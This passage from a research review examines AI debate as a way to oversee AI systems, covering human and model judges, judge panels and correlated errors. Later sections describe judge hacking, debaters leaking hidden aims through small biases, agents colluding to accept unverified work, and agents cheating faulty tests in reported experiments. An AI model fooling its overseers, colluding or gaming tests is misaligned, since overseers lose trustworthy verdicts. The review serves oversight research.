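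| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant. With debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. With consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 switched away from it. Consultancy still raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57% to 73% compared with 58% to 68%.

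The third condition tested whether people had learned something about the topic or only about the statement in dispute. Final accuracy in this condition was close to the first group's, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the increase was not significant, and the uncertainty range includes differences of more than ten points between the two debate conditions in either direction.

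### How much the low starting point explains

The debate group began well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, which makes its gain look larger. It had more room to improve, and guessing again would tend to move its accuracy towards 50% even if nobody had learned anything. If all 92 people had guessed again, their accuracy would have risen by nearly nine points on average.

However, most of them did not guess again. Only 23 people changed their answers. Of those who had been wrong, 35% switched, compared with 11% of those who had been right. If the same number had switched regardless of whether they had been right, accuracy would have risen by only about four points, so the debate must have moved some people towards the right answer.

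The other conditions give a better idea of how much debate improves accuracy. Participants in the group discussions first read a debate alone and answered again before talking to anyone. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one set of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another set of 105. Neither increase is significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests. When these two sets are combined with the original 92 people, accuracy across all 324 rose from 48.5% to 58.6%.

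That is a gain of about 10 points instead of 16, so the low start may account for more than a third of the headline result. The low start may have been bad luck, since 92 people guessing at random would do that badly about 6% of the time. The people in the debate condition who held a mistaken general belief also happened to be unusually misinformed. Before the debate, they chose the right statement only 20% of the time, compared with 30–38% for such people in the other conditions. They accounted for 11 of the 15 net corrections.

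Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than the gain in accuracy itself. Final accuracy differed by nine points between the two conditions, but the groups were so small that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

Even if debate does help by ten points, people who read one were still wrong about 40% of the time. Among people who judged after a debate, including those who would later discuss it, verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right more often, 75% of the time. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident, so a developer who relied on them alone would discard most of the ratings and still get one in four wrong. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts checked them, so a few of the "wrong" verdicts may be open to dispute.

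### People and models as judges

The same researchers gave the debates to eight AI models. The scores below are for models with no special instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
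| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after a consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

According to the paper's title, people correct their judgements through debate and weaker models do not. That is true of the change in accuracy, but the five larger models were right far more often than people both before and after the debate. Their training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debate gave them little new information, and a debater arguing for a falsehood could only mislead them.

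For the small models, much of the drop in accuracy came from the order of the arguments. The researchers showed every debate twice, once with each side first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. When the case for the true statement came first, Llama did better than it had without a debate. Showing both orders gives neither side an advantage on average, but it does not make a judge with this bias rely more on the content of the arguments.

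To make the models' starting point more like people's, the researchers also told them to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief. This lowered the larger models' accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised it by ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, with no significant change for the other three. When the models held a mistaken belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%.

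However, an instructed belief may be a poor imitation of a real one. Each model was told to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept the mistaken belief may just have given more weight to the first instruction.

The three studies that used both human and model judges had different results on which were more accurate. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people were more accurate than models by 12 points after a debate and by 24 after a consultancy. In the COVID-19 study, people and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate after a debate, at 70.1% and 69.8%. In the study of unfamiliar science, the larger models were much more accurate than people but gained less from debate.

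Equal accuracy does not mean that a model can replace a person. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a human judge gave the same verdict on 68% of debates. At their accuracy rates, the two judges would have agreed on 58% if their mistakes were unrelated, so they were only somewhat alike in which claims they got wrong. The researchers then had the model imitate each human participant, given that person's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. Its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%, but it did not agree with the participants more often.

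Results from model judges therefore don't reliably predict whether debate will help people. Most published results come from model judges, and the positive results for people come from fewer than 700 participants, over 500 of whom were in a single study.

### Why the results differ

Debate has helped most when the debaters could show the judge evidence that the judge lacked and could trust. Kenton and colleagues directly varied whether the debaters had information that model judges lacked. They used one set of science questions in two forms, one of which gave the debaters an expert's explanation that the judge could not see. Among the studies with human judges, the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues came closest to this comparison. Everyone could look at the story, but only some people were also shown selected passages from it, and the passages helped.

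The results for people fit this explanation. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues and in the one on unfamiliar science both started near 50% accuracy. After a debate with verified quotations, the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time. Those in the science study, who could not check what the debaters said, reached about 59%. Lack of prior knowledge cannot explain the difference, since both groups started with so little. The verified quotations might explain it, but so might other differences between the studies. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, let judges ask questions, and told them the right answer after each debate so that they could improve.

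**The capability gap.** A judge as capable as the debaters may have little to learn from them, and a far weaker judge may not be able to follow them. Kenton and colleagues' results on questions with no text hidden from the judge fit this pattern, since debate helped GPT-3.5 but not the weakest judge or the one that matched the debaters. Both Kenton and colleagues and Khan and colleagues varied the judge's strength, the latter on questions with hidden texts. Michael and colleagues varied the debaters' skill by comparing human debaters with GPT-4, using human judges.

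*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats the gap as a quantity to be measured. Models of different strengths played four games, Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames, in which one side does the overseeing and the other tries to get past it. In Mafia, for example, five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion and voting. The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. On the usual scale, for an overseer whose rating is lower by some gap:

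overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

An overseer wins 36% of the time when it is 100 points behind, 24% when it is 200 behind, and 9% when it is 400 behind.

In Mafia, skill in both roles rose roughly linearly with a model's general ability, and it rose faster for the villagers than for the killer. If the models on both sides become more capable together, detection therefore improves faster than deception. But if only the killer's model improves, the villagers' chance of winning drops as the formula describes. The researchers tested only one arrangement of the game, with a single killer, and other arrangements might scale differently.

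All the players were models, and it is hard to place people on the same scale. In the study of unfamiliar science, people knew the least about the topics but still benefited, while Gemma and the other small models did not. A person who knows nothing about mirror life may still be better than a small model at noticing that a debater has dodged a question. The researchers suggest that the gap may explain some of their results, but they chose their judges from existing models and did not vary the gap systematically.

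A judge that knows nothing about a question has more to gain from debate than one that usually gets the answer right. A judge that is right 93% of the time can gain at most seven percentage points, and every debate includes someone trying to talk it out of the right answer. In the study of unfamiliar science, people who were less confident beforehand improved by about four points more than those who were more confident, but the difference was not statistically significant.

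Low confidence also makes people easier to mislead when nobody is arguing back. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed factual questions with AI models that argued for true or false claims. When people were unsure, the models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were less persuasive than truths only to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. These conversations had a single AI speaker, so they resemble consultancy. The results suggest that judges who know little most need an opposing debater, provided they can tell which side is right.

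Nobody has varied people's prior knowledge directly in a debate experiment. Rahman and colleagues recruited people according to their beliefs, and the study of unfamiliar science sorted them by their answers, so in both cases the groups may have differed in other ways, such as education or trust in scientists. The experimenters assigned beliefs only to the model judges. A cleaner test would be to teach some randomly chosen people about a topic before the debate and leave the others uninformed.

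## How judges are misled, and what panels of judges correct

Two judges who are both right 80% of the time can be very different to argue in front of. Suppose the first makes random mistakes and has an 80% chance of being right on any question, while the second has some mistaken beliefs and so always gets the same 20% of questions wrong. If each judge answers every question 11 times, with no memory of earlier answers, and the majority answer counts, the first judge's accuracy rises to about 99% and the second's stays at 80%.

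Repeating a judgment reduces random error but not systematic error, which recurs whenever the same question comes up. Systematic error is also more dangerous in a debate, because a debater can learn which falsehoods a judge believes and build its case on them, whereas it can't predict random errors.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, attributes systematic error to people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers what such errors could do if AI agents take over AI safety research, where many tasks have no clear criteria for success. Mistakes that people consistently miss could add up to a convincing but badly wrong assessment that a system is safe, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

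The apparent success of simple oversight methods in some early work may have hidden the problem. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalysed that work and found that the human raters probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. Raters will lose that advantage as models improve.

### Judge hacking

Judge hacking is when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. For example, suppose a company gives each of 23 customers a random code from a list of 365. Alice claims that probably no two customers share a code, and Bob, the honest debater, disputes that step. Alice is wrong, because the chance that at least two customers share a code is 50.7%. But many people would compare 23 with 365 and side with her. Bob has named the faulty step, as cross-examination requires, and he still loses. Adding more judges won't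 help if most of them reason the same way.

Bob would do better if he could explain that 23 customers form 253 pairs, any of which might clash. People's first impressions may be systematically wrong on a question they would get right after an explanation, so a protocol that shows them only the question makes judge hacking easier.

The same weakness can defeat an honest argument, even when raters judge 99% of its steps correctly. Suppose the argument has 1,000 sound steps, and raters reliably misjudge ten. If they check one step at random, they wrongly reject the argument 1% of the time. But an opponent who knows which ten they misjudge can make raters check one of those ten in every debate and always win.

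In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) examine how judges can be misled in recursive debates, which split claims into smaller claims. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and they call urgently for solutions. They argue that developers need to know how judges perform on the worst claims a debater can steer them to, not just on typical ones. They also suggest that juries could reduce the risk if their members are diverse enough not to share biases.

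*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might exploit a "bug" in the human judge, just as it might exploit one in the software running the debate. It might also try bribes or threats, which could work even if it couldn't carry them out, as long as the judge believed them. Or a losing debater could complicate the dispute on purpose so that the outcome depends more on chance, as Go players sometimes do when they are behind.

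Model judges have weaknesses of their own. In two of the 24 wrongly judged debates that Kenton and colleagues read, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested model judges for simpler biases. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, while the stronger MiniMax models changed 12–15%. A measure of how much meaningless padding swayed the judges fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The stronger judges were harder to exploit in these ways, but a debater could still gain something by padding its speeches.

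### Allowing for errors in unknown places

If developers knew which questions people get wrong, they could avoid asking people those questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol for the harder case, in which people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions but nobody knows which. Alice again defends a claim and Bob attacks it.

1. Bob commits to a rule that picks out the questions on which he will reject people's answers.
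2. The judge tests the rule on a sample of questions to check that it rejects no more than a share *ε* of them.
3. Alice and Bob hold the debate.
4. Whenever the debate depends on an answer that Bob's rule rejects, he may replace it with any answer he likes.

Bob's rule may be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it whether it would reject each question. This would hold Bob to the rule, as in cross-examination. But the copy must have worked out a good strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

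If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold whichever fraction *ε* of the answers were wrong. If this limit applied only to the questions in a single argument, it would work much like the earlier rules against fragile arguments. It would allow a claim supported by a comfortable majority of studies but rule out a proof that needs every step to be right.

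The limit is much harder to define for questions in general. If people are wrong on only 1% of the million questions they ordinarily meet, trained debaters could send them questions only from those 10,000. People would then be wrong in every debate, even though the assumption about their accuracy would still be true. Developers can instead measure *ε* on the questions trained debaters actually raise, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

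In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure *ε* when there are no right answers to compare people's answers with. Irving replies that larger teams with more expertise and time could supply better answers for some questions. Developers could also raise *ε* until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly. He admits this second method is not ideal. It provides only as much protection as is possible while debate stays useful, which may be less than developers need.

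Dai also worries that Bob has too much power to reject answers. The questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could reject people's answers to all of them and stay within his limit. An honest Alice could then rely only on what she could prove without human judgement.

### What persuasion experiments imply

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

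This is a strong reason not to rely on ratings from people who have heard from only one AI system. It also suggests that a human expert would be a poor opponent for an AI debater, because the audience might side with the AI even when the expert was right. But an experiment that measures how far people change their minds does not show whether their judgements became less accurate.

A judge who is misled by one-sided persuasion might not be misled in a debate between two equally persuasive systems. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, persuasive skill made model judges less accurate only when nobody argued back. If the two sides' skill cancels out, the verdict depends on the evidence and the judge's leanings. An equally skilled opponent doesn't protect the judge from those leanings, which the liar can appeal to and the honest debater has to argue against.

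The opponent also has to be equally persuasive. Using a copy of the same model doesn't guarantee this, because debaters tend to argue better for what they believe. A developer who knows only that AI is persuasive can't predict which side will benefit.

### Steering a judge with true statements

A judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. In the earlier example of a coding agent's report, suppose the honest challenger could choose from 20 true facts, any of which would show that the report was false. If it always picked facts that made a rival supplier's software look bad, the manager would correctly reject the report but might later turn down the better supplier. Verifying the quotations or counting correct verdicts would not reveal the problem.

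Holland and colleagues give this a general form. A debater has an official task, such as winning the debate, and may also have a hidden aim. It then chooses a strategy with the highest value of:

task success + *λ* × success at the hidden aim

The number *λ* is the weight the debater gives the hidden aim relative to the task. The debater may use only strategies that keep its chance of winning above an acceptable level. If many arguments would win, it can choose among them for their side effects without breaking the debate's rules.

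In their worked case, the debater's hidden aim is to reveal information about a hypothesis that the judge isn't assessing. They measure success as the number of bits by which everything the judge sees reduces uncertainty about that hypothesis, beyond what the question already reveals. The debater does this by slightly biasing its probability estimates, as in the earlier discussion of judges whose answers vary. Doubling a small bias roughly quadruples the information it reveals, but the chance of winning hardly changes until the bias is large enough for the judge to detect. They call the range between no bias and a detectable one a "strategic window".

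The result is purely theoretical and concerns what someone could infer from the debate. A human judge might not notice a pattern of tiny biases, although another AI system reading the debate could. People are probably easier to influence through the choice and order of facts, which the calculation does not cover. The extra check that Holland and colleagues propose covers only the kind of leak they studied, so a debate that passes it could reveal hidden information in other ways.

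### When a little checking makes a judge worse

In one small experiment, letting judges check some facts for themselves backfired. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three imaginary worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges were also models, either Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. They couldn't read the descriptions, but they could ask another model whether the text supported a particular statement, which it was supposed to answer with "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

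| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest wins with the 70B judge | Dishonest wins with the 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each percentage comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39. With so few debates, the true rate for 20 questions could still be several percent.

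Some judges turned against the honest debater because the checker gave a misleading answer. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The checker should have replied "not addressed" but replied "no", which made a broadly true statement look false. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes were of this kind. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then treated the checker's "yes" as a reason to believe that debater's whole case. This accounted for about 80% of its new mistakes.

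A better checker would prevent many mistakes of the first kind. To avoid the second kind, a judge also has to know what is worth checking. In cross-examination, the opponent picks the step to check and has an incentive to pick one that matters. These judges picked the steps themselves, and the experiment did not test whether they would have done better if the debaters had picked. It also did not include human judges, who may be better or worse at finding the decisive point.

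### The arithmetic of panels

Another defence is to use several judges. If three judges each have a probability *p* of being right and their errors are independent, the probability that a majority is right is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that all three judges are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. For judges who are 65% accurate, the sum is 27.5% plus 44.4%, or about 72%. With seven such judges, the majority would be right 80% of the time. But if all the judges are wrong on the same items, the majority is right 65% of the time, however many judges there are.

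Panels also reduce accuracy when their members are usually wrong. Three independent judges who are each 45% accurate have a 42.5% chance of reaching a correct majority, and with seven judges the chance falls to 39%. If a debater can steer the dispute to a question that most people get wrong, a larger panel makes the debater more likely to win.

Real panels fall somewhere between independent errors and identical ones. One way to model this is to let the probability of a right verdict vary from item to item, so that some are easy for every judge and others are hard for every judge. The error correlation, *ρ*, is then 0 if the judges' errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always right or wrong together. For judges who are 65% accurate on average, with the probability following a beta distribution (a standard choice for this kind of model), the results are:

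| Error correlation | Accuracy of three judges | Accuracy of seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 66.1% | 66.7% |
| 0.7 | 65.4% | 65.5% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |

A moderate correlation removes most of the benefit. At 0.5, seven judges do worse than three would if their errors were independent.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found even higher correlations among copies of one model. On LLMBar, a test in which judges compare two answers, they ranged from 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and from 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Predictions of a panel's accuracy that assumed the judges were independent were typically off by 8 percentage points on this test and 9 on another, while those that accounted for the correlation were typically off by less than one point. Panels that mixed models from different families were also less accurate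 than independence would predict.

Two other studies of model judges found little or no benefit from panels. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten possible three-judge panels was 89.61% accurate, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. When judges debated one another, no group did better than its strongest member had done alone. The researchers limit this finding to right-or-wrong verdicts and the one discussion procedure they used.

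*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined high-confidence errors by Jev, a specialised judging model. The researchers gave the same items to a panel of three language models more capable than Jev and took the median of their verdicts. The panel gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 82 of the 83 items that all three rated. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, since several capable models confidently disagreed with it. But if the key is right, the panel would have made a developer more confident in almost all of these errors without correcting them.

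How a panel combines its scores also matters. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that a single faulty judge can bias a standard panel of models without limit. If four judges give scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 and a fifth malfunctions and gives 100, the average is 25.6 but the median is still 7. A median or another robust method protects a panel from one bad judge, but it can't correct an error that most of the panel makes.

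### Panels of people after a debate

People have more varied knowledge and experience than copies of one model, so a human panel may have more to gain. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this with the debates on unfamiliar science described earlier. The researchers grouped verdicts that people had reached alone, including those of people who later joined a discussion, and calculated how each group would have voted. In a confidence-weighted vote, one person who is 90% confident counts for more than two people who are each 40% confident, so a minority can win.

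Some people also discussed the debate and then answered again. Groups of two to four talked for 3–10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. In other sessions, one person exchanged short messages with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements.

| Procedure | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
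| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The first two rows give the accuracy of group decisions, and the last two give the accuracy of individuals. Only the gains from voting are statistically significant.

Debate raised the accuracy of the panels' votes by about 19 points, compared with about 13 for the individual judges who voted. A majority vote exaggerates any distance from 50%, so the larger gain doesn't show that debate works better on panels. The individuals' accuracy rose from about 47% to 61%, and with those accuracies the majority vote of three independent judges would have risen from about 46% to 66%, a gain of 20 points. A fairer measure of what voting adds is how much more accurate the votes were than the individuals after the debate. The difference was only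 one or two points for a simple majority and about four for the weighted vote.

The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups. If there were 72 groups, the weighted vote was right in only two more of them than the simple vote, both before and after the debate. Weighting helps only if the people who are right are also more confident. In these debates they were, but a skilful speaker can make people confident without making them right, as the consultants in the same study did. A dishonest debater facing a weighted panel might do best by making the few people who already agree with it very sure of themselves.

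Discussion did not help. Among the 127 people who talked to one another, the number with the right answer fell from 80 to 79. Talking to the AI models raised accuracy by three percentage points, which could easily be chance. A developer with several human raters would therefore do at least as well to collect their verdicts separately and count them, which is also easier than arranging a meeting.

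### Panels of AI models after a debate

The same researchers tested panels of three and seven AI models. They told some members to hold a correct general belief about the topic and others a mistaken one. Each debate went to two panels that differed in one member's belief, so the majority started with the correct belief in one panel and the mistaken belief in the other. Accuracy close to 50% is therefore largely a result of the design, and the important test is whether the debate or the discussion moved panels away from 50%.

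Voting barely improved accuracy. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under a simple vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% under a weighted one, but neither increase was significant. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. When most members of a panel shared a mistaken belief, voting preserved the mistake, as Voudouris, Witte and Akata had predicted.

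Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% on panels whose majority had started with the correct belief. These figures imply that it rose only from about 5% to 6% on panels whose majority had started with the mistaken belief. When the majority starts out correct, a simple vote already gives the right verdict, so discussion can only leave it unchanged or make it wrong.

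The discussions mostly produced conformity. In panels of three copies of the same model, members in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for members of the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. In panels of identical models, minority members who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong.

| Panel | Minority members who gave up a right answer | Minority members who gave up a wrong answer |
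|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Across the panels of copies, minority members who were right had been more confident than those who were wrong, so low confidence does not explain why the correct members gave in. The researchers suggest that the incorrect views may have been more persuasive, or models may have held mistaken beliefs more stubbornly even though the instructions had the same form.

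For the varied panels, the researchers drew judges from five models and gave them different demographic profiles. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. For panels of three, the difference between varied judges and copies was in the same direction but not significant. The researchers changed the models and profiles together, so they can't tell which helped. They also didn't test voting with varied panels, which might have worked as well as discussion without the risk of conformity.

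None of these panels, human or model, faced a debater trying to exploit its members' shared mistakes. The researchers assigned the debaters' statements in advance and did not tell the debaters what the judges believed. A debater trained against a particular panel could learn which errors most of the judges share, and would then need to persuade only a majority.

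## Collusion and shared errors among the agents

Adding judges to a panel helps little if they all make the same mistakes. The agents that advise a judge can also fail together, even deliberately. A critic might understate the flaws of the system being rated, or two debaters might coordinate their arguments to reach a result that suits them both.

### Why agreement can mislead a judge

Agents collude when they are supposed to check one another but instead act together against the judge's interest. They may agree to this explicitly, as when one proposes that they approve each other's work and the other accepts. They may also collude tacitly. Two reviewers who check each other's work every day might each learn that if they are lenient, the other will be lenient in return.

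Agents can make correlated errors without coordination or motive. For example, two honest agents that learned the same falsehood from similar training data will both approve an answer that contains it.

Suppose 20 out of 100 answers are faulty and two agents check them all. Each agent approves every sound answer and misses 20% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, an answer that both approve has about a 1% chance of being faulty. If they miss the same ones, the chance is nearly 5%. If they have instead agreed to approve everything, it is 20%, the same as with no check. The judge can't tell from the two approvals which case applies.

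In a debate, an opponent may also fail to mention a serious flaw in an argument because it is colluding, or because it is honest but has the same blind spot as the other debater. The judge, who reasonably assumes that an opponent would mention any serious flaw it knew of, may then trust the argument too much.

An investigator may find messages that record an explicit agreement. Tacit coordination may show up only as a pattern in the verdicts. Correlated errors involve no intent, so searching for suspicious behaviour won't help find them.

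### What debaters could gain by colluding

The rewards in an ordinary debate, *r* and 1 − *r*, always add up to 1, so no deal between the agents can leave both better off.

This changes if both agents also value something besides the reward. Suppose the honest debater would win if it argued well, but each agent values a wrong verdict at *s*, for example because that verdict would approve a system that shares their aims.

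| What the honest debater does | Honest debater's payoff | Dishonest debater's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues well and wins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Throws the debate | *s* | 1 + *s* | 1 + 2*s* |

Acting alone, the honest debater deliberately loses the debate only if *s* is greater than 1, meaning it values a wrong verdict more than winning. The threshold is the same even if its best arguments would win only some of the time.

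If the agents can compensate each other, any positive *s* is enough for collusion to benefit both. When *s* is 0.1, deliberately losing the debate lowers the honest debater's payoff by 0.9 and raises the other's by 1.1. Both are better off if the other debater transfers any amount between 0.9 and 1.1 to the honest one.

The payment could be a favour in another debate. Suppose Alice has the honest side in one debate and Bob has it in the next. If each argues well in the debate where they have the honest side, each earns 1 in total. If each deliberately loses that debate, each earns 1.2. But if Alice loses hers on purpose and Bob doesn't return the favour, Alice ends up with 0.1 and Bob with 2.1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by arguing well whatever the other does, even though both would gain from a deal. They would need some reason to trust each other, such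 as a long series of debates in which either could retaliate.

Copies of one model may find such a deal easier to make. If training has given the model a hidden preference for some wrong verdict, both copies have it. Each copy can also expect the other to reason as it does, so a copy that decides to throw its debate has grounds to expect the same in return, even without discussion. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites research in which models that could not communicate were more likely to settle on the same choice if they came from the same family.

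If the model has no such preference, *s* is zero and its copies gain nothing by colluding, although they still share blind spots. A developer can use the rules of the debate to set *r* but not *s*.

### Similar mistakes in different models

A developer might try to avoid shared blind spots by using models from different companies. How well this works depends on how similar their mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a formula that, like Cohen's kappa, adjusts for chance agreement:

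similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right would both be right on 64% of them and both be wrong on 4%, so their chance agreement is 68%. If they agree on 84% of the questions, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

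Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 models from a public leaderboard on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, a developer who upgrades both the system under study and an outside critic may get a more capable but less independent critic.

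Models also gave higher marks to answers from models that resembled them. Nine models marked free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the answer key, and all nine showed this bias even after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Keeping a model from judging its own answers doesn't remove this bias.

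The study's findings are correlations, and the researchers could not make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The study gives good reason to doubt that models from different developers are independent, but it doesn't show how often two current models would miss the same flaw in a long report or a codebase.

### Agents that accept each other's unverified work

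Cahyono's own experiments are about collusion that develops when two agents interact repeatedly. In each round, each agent examined a small program and recorded whether it had a bug. The agents then exchanged evidence in messages of up to 200 characters, and each accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after seeing its partner's complete log. But the logs were at least 2,000 characters long, so neither agent could send one, and rejecting was the only verdict that followed the rules. An agent earned 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work, so accepting usually earned the points.

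Nobody told the agents to collude, but the game encouraged it. Cahyono considered a pair's collusion established after two rounds in which both agents accepted, and saved 15 such histories for each of three models. Nine of the 45 began with an explicit agreement. In one, a Gemini agent wrote, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In the other 36, the agents came to accept each other's work without an explicit agreement.

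Cahyono then resumed the same histories under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the rounds that followed.

| Condition | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
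| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A new agent replaces one partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| A new agent replaces one partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents lose their memory, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour. But stopping the reward did not undo what the agents had learned. When a new agent replaced one of the pair after the reward had stopped, the pair's collusion rate fell to zero because the new agent always rejected unverified work. The remaining agent still accepted it in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

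The agents kept colluding because of their memory, and part of that memory was often enough to sustain the collusion. Deleting the past chat ended collusion between GPT-6 Luna agents but had no effect on collusion between DeepSeek agents.

When Cahyono later removed the character limit and planted faulty programs, agents that had colluded accepted only 2 out of 135, so they were not conspiring to pass bad work. But an acceptance was supposed to show that an agent had examined the complete record, and the agent had only found a short summary plausible. A judge who relied on two such acceptances would wrongly think the work had passed that examination.

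The persistence rates may be too high for agents in general, since Cahyono used only pairs that had begun colluding within ten rewarded rounds. All the main results also come from one kind of task.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour just by seeing it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. A correct program would fail that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. Vaid ran 20,111 agents across 17 experiments.

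Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

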